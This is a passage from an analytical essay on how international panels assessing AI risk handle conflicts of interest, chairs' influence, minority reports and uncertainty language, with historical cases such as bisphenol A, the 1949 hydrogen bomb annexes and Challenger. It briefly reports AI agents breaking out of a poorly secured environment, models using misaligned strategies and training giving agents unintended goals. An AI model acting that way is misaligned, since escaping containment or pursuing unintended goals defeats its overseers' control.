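So the requirement catches extreme cases and leaves most others to the appointing officials. A limit on nationalities is much easier to enforce, because nationalities can be counted. That may be one reason the UN resolution has such a limit but no rule about viewpoints. Its other criteria are expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance.

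### Strong opinions and conflicts of interest

In 1997, Congress gave the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, their own version of the rules. The academies must publish the names of proposed committee members for comment. They must also try to avoid appointing anyone with a conflict of interest, and must publicly disclose the conflict if the appointment is unavoidable. Under their 2003 policy, an interest is a conflict if it could significantly impair a member's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage.

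Under that policy, a strong opinion is a possible bias, which is a different problem. The academies deal with bias mainly by appointing people with different backgrounds and views, but they don't appoint anyone who is too committed to a position to consider evidence against it.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, makes nearly the same distinction. Under its 2011 policy, a scientist who sincerely holds a view and doesn't stand to gain from it has no conflict of interest. Governments and observer organisations nominate most of the authors, and elected groups of scientists choose among them. Each chapter team should reflect a range of scientific views and backgrounds, include people from developing countries, and mix newcomers with veterans.

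Neither policy would bar Bengio or LeCun for their views on extinction. But a panel comparing designs for safe AI should treat both men as having a conflict of interest, because their organisations, LawZero and AMI Labs, each have a design to promote.

The European Union (2025) is stricter and wants the experts on the scientific panel for its AI Act to be independent of any company that provides AI systems. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties doubts that officials can manage conflicts case by case, because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics. Excluding company staff keeps out the people who know the newest models best. But including them can cause problems even if they behave perfectly. The InterAcademy Partnership warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that allegations of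 bias can undermine a fully competent panel's report.

### The two international AI bodies

Bengio leads both of the main international assessments of AI.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park | a General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |
| Authors | a writing team of over 30 | 40 members, with three-year terms |
| Leadership | Bengio, who has "ultimate responsibility" | Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, whom the members elected |
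| Role of governments | over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers | the General Assembly appoints the members but doesn't approve the findings |
| Scope | emerging risks of general-purpose AI | opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military |
| Company staff | among the reviewers | among the members |

The Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several rounds of review in its front matter. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the government nominees, senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society read a combined draft. The writers use the comments "where appropriate", so no reviewer has a veto.

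Four of the 24 senior advisers (Hinton, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang) were Bengio's co-authors on the 2024 *Science* article that named extinction as a possible outcome. But the advisers also included Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has predicted that AI will raise productivity only modestly over ten years. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group.

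LeCun isn't among the named writers, senior advisers or reviewers, though Meta, his employer until 2025, was one of the companies that reviewed the draft. He may have declined an invitation, so his absence doesn't show that Bengio kept him out. Without him, the sceptics on these lists are mostly people who distrust the forecasts, rather than people who aren't worried at all.

The UN sought members for its panel through an open call. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's FAQ, and about 1.5% of them got a seat. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates before the Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a list. The Inquirer reported that the United States objected to the "nontransparent way" the members were chosen. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine saw a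 possible conflict of interest in an expert whom Russia had nominated.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, among them a philosopher, a physician and an expert on children's rights. None of the biographies mentions virology or nuclear weapons. The members' nationalities are more varied than the countries they work in, since eight have posts at American universities but only two of those eight are on the panel as Americans.

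The panel also includes staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Guterres told a United Nations press conference that members would be "independent of any government, company, or institution". His description refers to the capacity in which they serve, but these members' employers still have a stake in AI.

Candidates for the UN Scientific Panel on AI had to disclose all conflicts of interest when they were nominated, and members must keep doing so, but the public can't see these disclosures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, looked for declarations by individual members and found none. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database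 of its experts' declarations, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues stress that they have no evidence of capture. They also disclose that Dignum served on the UN body that proposed the panel.

Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges close links between the panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such links are a more distant interest than a salary from an AI company, but published declarations of interest would let readers judge both.

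Part of the trouble comes from the resolution. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and left the panel's rules of procedure undefined. At the IPCC, member states set these rules together, including the policy on conflicts of interest.

The panel still worked quickly. It first met in March 2026, and by July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) had published a preliminary report, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. On 21 September it released a brief on the Hugging Face attack.

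The two bodies overlap too much to count as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio leads both, and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are also members of the UN panel. Both reports even call the policymakers' problem an "evidence dilemma".

### How often chance leaves a view out

If a fraction p of a field holds some view, and an organiser picks n researchers at random, the chance that none of them holds it is

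P(no holder) = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of the field that holds the view | Panel of 12 has no holder | Panel of 40 has no holder | Panel size for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 67% | 299 |
| 5% | 54% | 13% | 59 |
| 10% | 28% | 1.5% | 29 |
| 26% | 3% | 0.0006% | 10 |

A small panel will therefore often lack anyone who holds a view shared by 5% of the field, even if the organiser is fair. The last row uses the share of respondents in AI Impacts' survey who put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 25% or more. If the survey represents the field, a random panel of 40 would almost never lack such a person, so their absence from a real panel of that size would suggest that the cause was how members were chosen rather than chance.

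Chance can also tilt a panel, even if nobody is silenced. Suppose researchers are evenly divided over whether the risk is above 10%. A random panel of 12 would split nine to three or worse about one time in seven. A random panel of 40 would split 30 to 10 or worse, the same proportion, only about one time in 450.

Organisers don't pick panels at random, and those who look for eminent people will reproduce whatever mix of opinions eminent people have. Calculating the results of random selection is still useful as a baseline, because it shows how much imbalance would occur by chance.

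A missing view matters more when a panel works by consensus. Ressa told reporters in July that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the report was "the minimum we all agree on", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. If that is right, a single determined member could weaken a finding or keep it out. One member with LeCun's views, or one who thinks disaster is nearly certain, could then have far more influence than one seat in 40 suggests. The published disclaimer claims only "broad consensus", which is a less strict standard than the one Ressa described.

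Ressa also called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That would follow if a panel could only understate a danger, but 40 people who share a mistaken assumption can overstate it just as easily.

### Reserved seats

Organisers could guarantee a minority view a seat instead of leaving it to chance. One seat on a panel of 12 is 8% of the membership, which slightly over-represents a view held by 5% of the field and gives a view held by 1% eight times its share. If a field had twenty views with 5% support each, a panel of 12 would have to leave some out.

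Reserving a seat for a dissenter also changes what readers can infer from seeing one on the panel. If 5% of the field held a view, a random panel of 12 would include at least one person who held it about 46% of the time, compared with 99% if 30% of the field did. Such a person's presence on a random panel is therefore mild evidence of wider support, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. If the organisers reserved the seat, the person would be there in either case, so the ratio would be 1 and their presence would not be evidence of wider support. Organisers who reserve a seat should say so, because readers may otherwise take a guaranteed dissenter as a sign that many researchers agree with him, which would be a form of false balance.

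The best reason to reserve a seat for someone is that they have knowledge the other members lack. A panel on extinction risk might want a researcher who builds world models and another who studies how training produces deception. Choosing them for their knowledge is better than choosing one person because he isn't worried and another because she puts the risk above 50%, because a member chosen to represent an opinion can hardly change it after reading the evidence, while a specialist can. If the aim is only to have an opinion heard, people who hold it can review the draft without taking a seat.

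### Whether the chair tilts the assessment

Bengio publicly warns that AI could destroy humanity, and he also leads two bodies that assess the evidence for that risk. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that in April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. The government's first stated reason was his position as chair of the Safety Report. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a programme that funds a project he leads. Kahl accepts that each arrangement may be proper on its own, but complains that nobody has shown who checks their combined effect.

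Defenders of the Safety Report can point to its review process, shared authorship and published evidence, which are good protection against exaggeration. Narayanan or Meta's reviewers could have objected to an alarming sentence, and any reader can look up the research behind it. These safeguards are weaker against a slanted choice of topics, because reviewers mostly comment on the text in front of them. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to emerging risks and dropped the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio, the chair, says that this followed extensive consultation and avoids duplicating the UN panel's work. His explanation is reasonable, but the narrower scope also suits his own views, since he worries most about future systems.

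Tucker and colleagues make the same complaint about the UN report. They find that it emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk, as some of the panel's most prominent members do in their own research, and that it doesn't explain how the panel ranked its topics. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, instead objects that the panel, in trying to sound neutral, defined AI in a way that leaves out the people who build it. Choosing a chair who was less worried about AI wouldn't necessarily have fixed this definition.

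One way to look for bias is to compare what Bengio says in his own name with what he says as co-chair. On 15 September he spoke to AFP about losing control of AI. Six days later, at a UN event, he distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from it, and said that the problem with shouting is that others can shout too. Ressa and Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind also criticised apocalyptic talk at the event, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

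The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the Hugging Face attack the same day. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and LeCun says much the same. The panel then calls Bengio's concern, that training can give agents goals of their own, "more insidious and grave," but it doesn't predict a severe loss of control.

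Colleagues appear to have moderated this text without removing the chair's priorities. It could also just reflect the evidence, since OpenAI itself concluded that its models had used misaligned strategies. To tell these explanations apart, a second team under a chair with different views would have to assess the same material. The two existing bodies can't provide that comparison because they have Bengio in common.

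If these safeguards justify accepting Bengio as chair, they should also justify accepting LeCun. Anyone who would still reject LeCun because of AMI Labs and his public certainty has to explain why LawZero and Bengio's warnings are different.

### What a famous member adds and costs

Having a Turing Award winner on a panel helps get its report read. The UN's press release quotes Bengio before it gives any findings. Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, brings attention from people who don't follow AI. The drawback outside the panel is that journalists may report what a famous chair says in an interview as if the whole panel had agreed to it.

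The drawback within the panel is deference. Suppose 40 equally accurate members begin with independent errors, but each moves some way towards the chair's opinion before they average their views.

| Weight each member gives the chair | Chair's share of the average | The 40 count as |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5% | 40 independent people |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 30% | 32% | 9 |
| 50% | 51% | 4 |

Even modest deference to the chair loses much of the benefit of a large panel, whether the chair is alarmed or calm about AI. Some deference is sensible on subjects the chair knows better, but members may also defer to him on others. A simple precaution is to have everyone write down their judgement before the chair gives his.

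## Minority reports and named dissent

Maria Ressa described the UN panel's report as the minimum that all 40 members could agree on. A member who thinks that minimum is wrong, or much too weak, may want readers to know. Panels can publish a disagreement in several ways, and some tell readers far more than others:

- Signed minority report. Members who reject part of the findings write their own text, and the panel prints it with the main one. Readers learn who disagrees and why.
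- Named reservation. A member accepts the report but puts an objection to one passage on record, often in a footnote.
- Recorded vote. In November 2020, outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted on whether one trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab could serve as the main evidence that it worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. A count like this is exact, but it doesn't include the reasons.
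- Unattributed disagreement. "Some experts disagree" could mean one person or half the panel.
- Resignation. The agency approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, and three of the advisers resigned. People who leave get attention, but they lose any say in what the panel does next.

### Rules for recording dissent

The US National Academies' *Our Study Process* says that any committee member who disagrees with the others may issue a dissenting opinion. A 2005 academies booklet, reprinted in EPA's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016), advises new members to seek consensus unless it would substantially weaken their conclusions. It adds that explaining a disagreement may be worth more than unanimous conclusions that are too limited to help anyone.

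Some members of a panel on misconduct in research used this right in 1992, when they refused to support its report. They objected in the National Academies' *Minority Statement* (1992) that the report's tone was unbalanced and that it was equivocal about what counts as misconduct. Under the National Academies' current review guidelines, a report can't appear until all its authors have approved the revised draft. A member could therefore also bargain in private by withholding approval, and readers would see only the compromise.

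Under the IPCC's rules, lead authors should identify differing views that have significant scientific or technical support, and give the arguments for them. If governments can't reach consensus when they approve a report, they must explain the differing views and record them on request. An IPCC author who disagrees with the result has no right to a signed minority report, but can withdraw. The economist Richard Tol withdrew from the team writing a 2014 summary because he found the draft too alarmist.

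The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food, has the strictest rules of the three. Its scientific panels decide by majority, and EU law requires them to record and publish every minority opinion. Since 2017, EFSA has also required every expert who takes part in adopting an opinion to declare for or against it. The *Implementing Rule of the Management Board of the European Food Safety Authority* has separate articles on minority opinions and on the confidentiality of what individuals say in meetings, so members can presumably argue freely in private and put their names only to objections they still hold at the end.

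### Bisphenol A and the duty to explain a disagreement

Manufacturers use bisphenol A to make some plastics and resins, and small amounts get into food from packaging. When the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed it in 2010, one panel member recorded a minority opinion. This member agreed that recent low-dose studies weren't good enough to justify a stricter limit on daily intake, but thought they raised enough doubt to make the existing limit temporary. By 2015 EFSA had a temporary limit, which it planned to reconsider after long-term American research, according to its *No consumer health risk from bisphenol A exposure*. Five years of new studies could explain the change, so it doesn't show that the dissent persuaded anyone.

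In April 2023 EFSA cut the limit 20,000-fold, from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day to 0.2 nanograms. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) rejected the new figure.

EU law requires the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to watch for disagreements with similar bodies, share its information with them and try to resolve the differences. If that fails, the two bodies must publish a joint report that clarifies the contentious issues and identifies the uncertainties in the data. Under a later change to the law, the report must also give the underlying reasons for the disagreement, including differences of method.

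The joint report by EFSA and EMA (2023) traces much of their disagreement to whether an immune change in mice should count as harmful. Young mice whose mothers had received bisphenol A had a higher percentage of a certain immune cell, which EMA doesn't dispute. EFSA counts such a change as harmful if the evidence as a whole indicates that it can lead to disease, while EMA wants direct evidence that it does.

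The BfR also criticised the experiment. The mice lived in polycarbonate cages, which are made from bisphenol A, so their true dose is unclear. And EFSA converted mouse doses into human ones using a study that measured only one or two animals at a time, for one hour. The BfR's own limit is 200 nanograms, a thousand times higher than EFSA's.

Britain's Committee on Toxicity (2023) noted that average consumers of every age exceed EFSA's limit by roughly 100 to 1,000 times. If the German limit is right, most of the same people are eating safely.

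EFSA and EMA concluded that they couldn't agree because they have different purposes, methods and definitions of harm. In December 2024 the European Commission banned bisphenol A in materials that touch food, after considering EFSA's assessment (European Commission, *Commission adopts ban of Bisphenol A in food contact materials*, 2024). Disagreement from EMA and the BfR didn't stop the ban, but anyone who doubts it can find out exactly where the agencies disagree. The duty to talk has also ended some disputes. EFSA's *Cases of potential scientific divergence* (2018) lists those over the pollutant perchlorate and two mould toxins as "solved", although it lists one with France over bisphenol A as "confirmed".

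Bengio and LeCun's disagreement about the Hugging Face attack is similar, since they accept the same facts but interpret them differently. Unfortunately, no law requires them to write a joint report about it.

### The hydrogen bomb annexes of 1949

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American physicists wanted to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which would be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion. Eight of the committee's nine members met in late October under their chairman, Robert Oppenheimer.

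In their joint report, the eight estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but all of them opposed such an effort. They disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the bomb, so they explained their reasons in two annexes.

Oppenheimer and five others signed the first statement. They feared that the hydrogen bomb might become a weapon of genocide, and thought the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage. They wrote that the United States should never build it, even if the Soviet Union might, because ordinary atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

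Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, signed the second annex. They used harsher language than the majority, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and wanted the president to tell the world that it was wrong on ethical grounds to start developing it. But their renunciation was less absolute than the majority's. They wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the bomb, and according to the joint report, they would have made America's own commitment depend on the Soviet response. Their annex might be called a concurring opinion, since they reached nearly the same verdict for partly different reasons.

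The commissioners backed the committee's advice by three to two, but President Truman rejected it and announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. The United States exploded its first full-scale thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a smaller one in August 1953. Nobody proposed the pledge, so there is no way to know whether it would have worked.

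Fermi and Rabi's fame can't have swayed the public much, because the annexes remained secret until the 1970s. Their reputations got them a hearing inside the government, but they lost the argument. They had good evidence for their technical claims. They argued that another country's test would probably be detectable, and American aircraft had picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test only weeks earlier. The committee's five-year estimate also held up well, although nobody in 1949 had thought of the design that finally worked. But Fermi and Rabi's main argument was moral, and a Nobel Prize in physics doesn't make someone an authority on morality.

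The committee did not record all of its disagreement. Glenn Seaborg, the absent member, had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort but couldn't conclude that the country should refrain from it. The joint report stated that no member was willing to endorse a high-priority programme, and didn't mention his letter. Readers therefore learned how the eight members who opposed the programme differed slightly among themselves, but not that the ninth leaned towards it.

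Signing also carried a risk. At a security hearing in 1954, officials questioned Oppenheimer about his opposition to the bomb and about Seaborg's letter, and he lost his access to nuclear secrets. A junior researcher at an AI company who is thinking of signing a minority report might reasonably worry about never getting another job in the industry.

### Feynman's appendix to the Challenger report

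The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. A presidential commission found that a rubber seal, called an O-ring, had failed in one of the booster rockets, and that cold weather had made it less springy. Richard Feynman, another Nobel laureate in physics, served on the commission and accepted this explanation. But he also wanted to report how badly NASA had judged the risk, and he threatened to take his name off the report unless the commission included what he wrote. His account appeared as an appendix under his name.

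Feynman had asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Working engineers estimated roughly 1 in 100, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

He could also compare these numbers with the record of earlier flights. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's boosters, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. The safety officer who compiled the figures thought that very careful work might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

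The shuttles flew another 110 times after Challenger, and NASA lost one more, Columbia, in 2003. The chance of exactly one loss in 110 flights is about 37% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and about 0.11% if it is 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated. The likelihood ratio in favour of the engineers' estimate is therefore about 330, even though NASA had redesigned the boosters after Challenger, which should have brought the risk closer to the managers' figure.

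Feynman is remembered for dropping a piece of O-ring into a glass of iced water during a televised hearing, but the evidence came from less famous people. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer had argued against launching in the cold, and their managers overruled them. General Donald Kutyna, another commissioner, later said that the astronaut Sally Ride had quietly given him NASA's data on cold O-rings, and that he steered Feynman towards the subject without revealing her part.

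So Feynman's fame drew attention to other people's evidence. It probably also got the appendix published, since the commission had much more to lose from his departure than from an obscure member's. But the case for 1 in 100 would be just as good if a clerk had written it down. Hinton's 10% and Huang's 0% are also far apart, but neither man can cite a record comparable to the 2,900 earlier flights.

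### Ice sheets and the argument for publishing dissent

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the panel couldn't agree on how to estimate it. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist, and three colleagues criticised the result in *Science* that year. They argued that seeking consensus can lead scientists to exclude or play down extreme outcomes, which governments also need to know about.

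Dang (2023) is slightly unfair in writing, in *Minority Reports*, that the IPCC left out the ice-sheet data altogether. The IPCC printed a warning beside its range for sea-level rise, adding that faster ice flow might contribute another 10 to 20 centimetres and that it couldn't rule out more. But many people repeated the range without the warning. The IPCC's next report, in 2013, included faster ice flow and gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres for the end of the century, though for a different set of emission scenarios.

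Consensus could just as easily have excluded the low end of the range. If members who share Hinton's views and members who share LeCun's had to agree on every sentence about extinction, they might delete the strongest claims on both sides, and readers would think the panel was more moderate than any of its members.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that dissenters often have particular data or insights that can be lost when a group settles on one position. The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue that unanimity is a poor test of quality because a unanimous panel may have pressed its doubters into silence. They would have more confidence in a conclusion if a minority that nobody could dismiss had argued against it, but still accepted that the minority got a fair hearing and that the conclusion could stand as the group's.

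Dang wants groups that can't agree to publish a majority report and a minority report together, as the US Supreme Court does. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who wrote many dissents there, found that nothing made a justice sharpen a majority opinion like a good dissent. In science, the Many Smiles Collaboration, in which 21 laboratories tested whether smiling makes people happier, included both believers and sceptics and promised them in advance that they could publish dissents. Nobody needed to, because the main paper could describe the remaining disagreements.

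Panels of the US National Institutes of Health had the same option from 1977 to 2013 and produced only three minority reports in more than 160 assessments. Dang takes this as a sign that allowing dissent doesn't lead to too much of it. But Solomon found that these panels typically met after the experts had reached agreement, so there was often little left to dissent from, whereas a panel on extinction from AI would have plenty.

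### The argument against

A famous dissenter can draw attention away from everyone else. If Hinton had published a dissent that called the 2026 International AI Safety Report complacent, or LeCun had joined and published one that called it hysterical, most newspapers would have written about the dissent. Feynman was right about the shuttle, but Ronald Fisher was just as famous when he wrongly doubted that smoking caused lung cancer.

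Dissent can also serve commercial interests. Tobacco companies, for example, would have welcomed a minority report in an official document. Dang regards this as perhaps the most serious objection to minority reports, and replies that dissenters should have to sign them. A signature helps, but it doesn't show who pays the signatory, so readers also need a declaration of interests, whether the dissenter is from Meta and finds a report too pessimistic or is from LawZero and finds it too optimistic. Dang also concedes that minority reports may not suit a group that special interests have already captured.

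Some people worry that panels would print fringe views. Dang thinks that members who respond to reasons can work out which objections are legitimate. But this gives the majority some power over which dissents readers see, and a majority can be wrong about that too. EFSA's members don't need their colleagues' approval, because the law requires the panel to record minority opinions.

The last objection is that dissent weakens the message. Dang cites evidence that even modest scientific disagreement lowers public support for environmental policies. If the disagreement is real and bears on the policy, though, somewhat lower support may be reasonable. Support falls too far when readers give one dissenter the weight of half the panel, as Koehler's experiments with paired comments suggest they might. A panel split thirty-nine to one should therefore print those numbers next to the dissent.

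These objections are strongest when a panel has solid evidence and its members nearly all agree, as with the causes of global warming. They are much weaker for the risk of human extinction from AI, where hiding the disagreement would mislead readers about the state of the field.

### What the AI reports record

Bengio and colleagues open the 2026 International AI Safety Report with a disclaimer that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or the governments that supported it. The writers jointly had "full discretion" over the content, and the government nominees gave only technical feedback.

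The disclaimer is sensible, because nobody could expect every contributor to believe every sentence. But it would apply whether every contributor accepted the chapter on loss of control apart from a few adjectives or a third of them thought it was badly wrong. Readers can't tell how many contributors objected, what they objected to, or which objections the writers considered and rejected. They can't even assume that Bengio agrees with the report, although he has ultimate responsibility for it.

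Hinton and Arvind Narayanan were both senior advisers, and the disclaimer covers them equally. Narayanan's doubts about estimates of extinction risk are public only because he and Sayash Kapoor published them elsewhere. By Beatty and Moore's standard, the report would be more credible if Narayanan stated that he disagreed with a passage but had received a fair hearing than if it only listed his name.

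A contributor's silence tells readers something only if there was a way to dissent. Suppose that anyone who seriously disagreed with a chapter would file a dissent 60% of the time if the rules allowed it. If a panel with such rules publishes no dissent, the likelihood ratio in favour of full agreement, as against one serious dissenter, is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. If the panel has no procedure for dissent, its reports never contain any, whatever the members think, and the ratio is 1. (The 60% is invented, and fear of offending a famous chair would lower it.)

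The series has recorded dissent at least once. The interim edition of May 2024 had a short section on differing views, in which a named member of the advisory panel objected that the report's language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. The objection was to tone rather than to a finding, but it shows that the format can include a named reservation without visible harm. The contents page of the 2026 edition lists no such section.

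The UN panel's claim of "broad consensus" allows for dissenters but doesn't identify them. If Ressa's description is right, members mostly dealt with disagreement by leaving things out, as the IPCC did with the ice sheets. The panel could still adopt EFSA's rule that minority opinions always appear. Until it does, the absence of dissent in its reports doesn't show that all 40 members agree.

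## How an assessment can report disagreement among famous researchers

Panels publish few dissents, so readers mostly learn about disagreement from the wording of the main text. A minister can learn from a careful sentence what researchers disagree about and why, whereas careless wording makes the dispute sound like a choice between trusting Hinton and trusting LeCun.

### The wording of the International AI Safety Report

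The 2026 edition's section on loss of control doesn't mention Hinton or LeCun. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion "varies greatly", with some experts considering loss of control implausible and others thinking it likely enough to merit attention because it would be so severe. They cite Field's survey and AI Impacts' 2023 survey to show that experts disagree, but they don't say what share of experts holds each view or give a time frame for either.

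They explain the reasons for the disagreement better, tracing it to different views on what AI systems will be able to do, whether the systems will tend to use those abilities against people, and where companies will deploy them. They add that people who find catastrophe implausible argue either that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour.

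The wording has changed with each edition. The table compares it with the wording in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

| Edition | Views on how likely loss of control is | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | "a subset of researchers" think it deserves consideration; its likelihood is "highly contentious" | none |
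| January 2025 | implausible; likely; or a modest likelihood that deserves consideration | the next several years |
| February 2026 | implausible; or likely enough to merit attention | none |

The 2025 wording was better because it separated researchers who expect loss of control from those who merely think a small risk deserves attention. In the 2026 edition, the same group could include someone who puts the probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 90%.

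The 2026 report's citations are also uneven. For the view that extinction is plausible, it cites the *Science* article by Bengio, Hinton and others, so readers can find the case made by people who believe it. For the opposite view it cites four papers, none of them by LeCun. Two of the four review the sceptics' arguments from outside. Roman Yampolskiy, one of the most alarmed researchers in the field, co-wrote one of these reviews, and Carina Prunkl, a lead writer of the report, co-wrote the other.

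Some of the disagreement may come from definitions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition of loss of control that people could act on, either in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. The 2026 report itself defines the term in two ways. In its summary, there is "no clear path" to regaining control, but in the main section, regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A researcher could easily think the first is much more likely than the second.

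Other documents can also repeat an assessment's description of disagreement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which also has Bengio as its first author, quotes the 2025 edition's three views word for word, so anyone who reads both documents is reading the same judgement twice.

Bengio and colleagues report a disagreement among economists more informatively in their section on jobs. They explain that economists differ partly because they assume different things about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. If it does, wages and employment could fall a lot. Readers can watch for whether AI reaches that point, but it is harder to know what to watch for when they are told only that "opinion varies greatly".

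### Grading evidence and agreement separately

The IPCC gives its authors a standard vocabulary for uncertainty. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the procedure:

1. Grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Several independent lines of good evidence make it robust.
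2. Grade the agreement as low, medium or high.
3. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, state a level of confidence, from very low to very high, or a probability. If only one of these holds, do so when possible.
4. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, report those two grades and stop.
5. Explain in the text how the team reached its grades, so that readers can check.

Confidence is not a probability. An author can have very high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

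The table applies the grades to some claims about AI. The grades are only illustrative, and a panel might well choose others.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents can break out of a badly secured test environment | robust | high |
| Training gives some agents goals that nobody intended | medium | medium |
| The risk of human extinction from AI by 2050 is at least 10% | limited | low |
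| The risk of human extinction from AI by 2050 is below 1% | limited | low |

The scale's main advantage, as the last two rows show, is that alarm and reassurance get the same grades, so neither can pass as the default view that the other side has to disprove.

The IPCC's separate vocabulary for probabilities works less well here. "Very unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 10%, so it could describe both Hinton's 10% and Huang's zero. The guidance recommends numbers over words when there is enough information. It also advises against using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know", which is how Hinton used 50% in 2023.

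The scale is most likely to mislead when people agree without evidence. Under the third step, a claim with high agreement can receive a confidence level even if the evidence is limited. Twelve researchers who have all read the same papers on why agents would seek control might agree completely, and so might twelve who have all given up on language models. Mastrandrea and colleagues know that groups converge and become overconfident, and they too suggest that members write down their judgements first. This protects against deference within the panel, but not against opinions the members already shared when they arrived.

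The grade "low agreement" covers an even split as well as a field with a small but respectable minority. A panel that has counted the researchers on each side should print the count beside the grade.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who taught at Delft, developed a method that ignores reputation and tests the experts instead. It is called the classical model, and *Expert Elicitation* describes the basic idea. Experts answer the questions that the client cares about, along with calibration questions from their own field whose true answers the analyst has or will soon get. In its usual form the method works like this:

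1. For every question, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. They should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value, a 45% chance that it lies between low and middle, a 45% chance that it lies between middle and high, and a 5% chance that it lies above the high value.
2. The analyst counts where the true answers to the calibration questions fell and works out a calibration score. This is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
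3. The analyst also scores how informative the expert is. Narrow ranges score higher than wide ones.
4. The expert's weight is calibration times informativeness, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 100%. Analysts often give a weight of zero to anyone whose calibration is too poor.
5. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts.

The calibration score for N questions is approximately

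calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here the p's are the four intended shares (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), the s's are the shares that actually occurred, and χ² is a standard statistical distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score falls quickly, as the following values show for 20 questions with errors evenly divided between too high and too low.

| True answers inside the expert's 90% ranges | Calibration score |
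|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 1 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 14 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.006 |

Experts are often overconfident. In a reliability study for Australia's Department of Defence, the average expert's 90% ranges contained the true value only 36% of the time.

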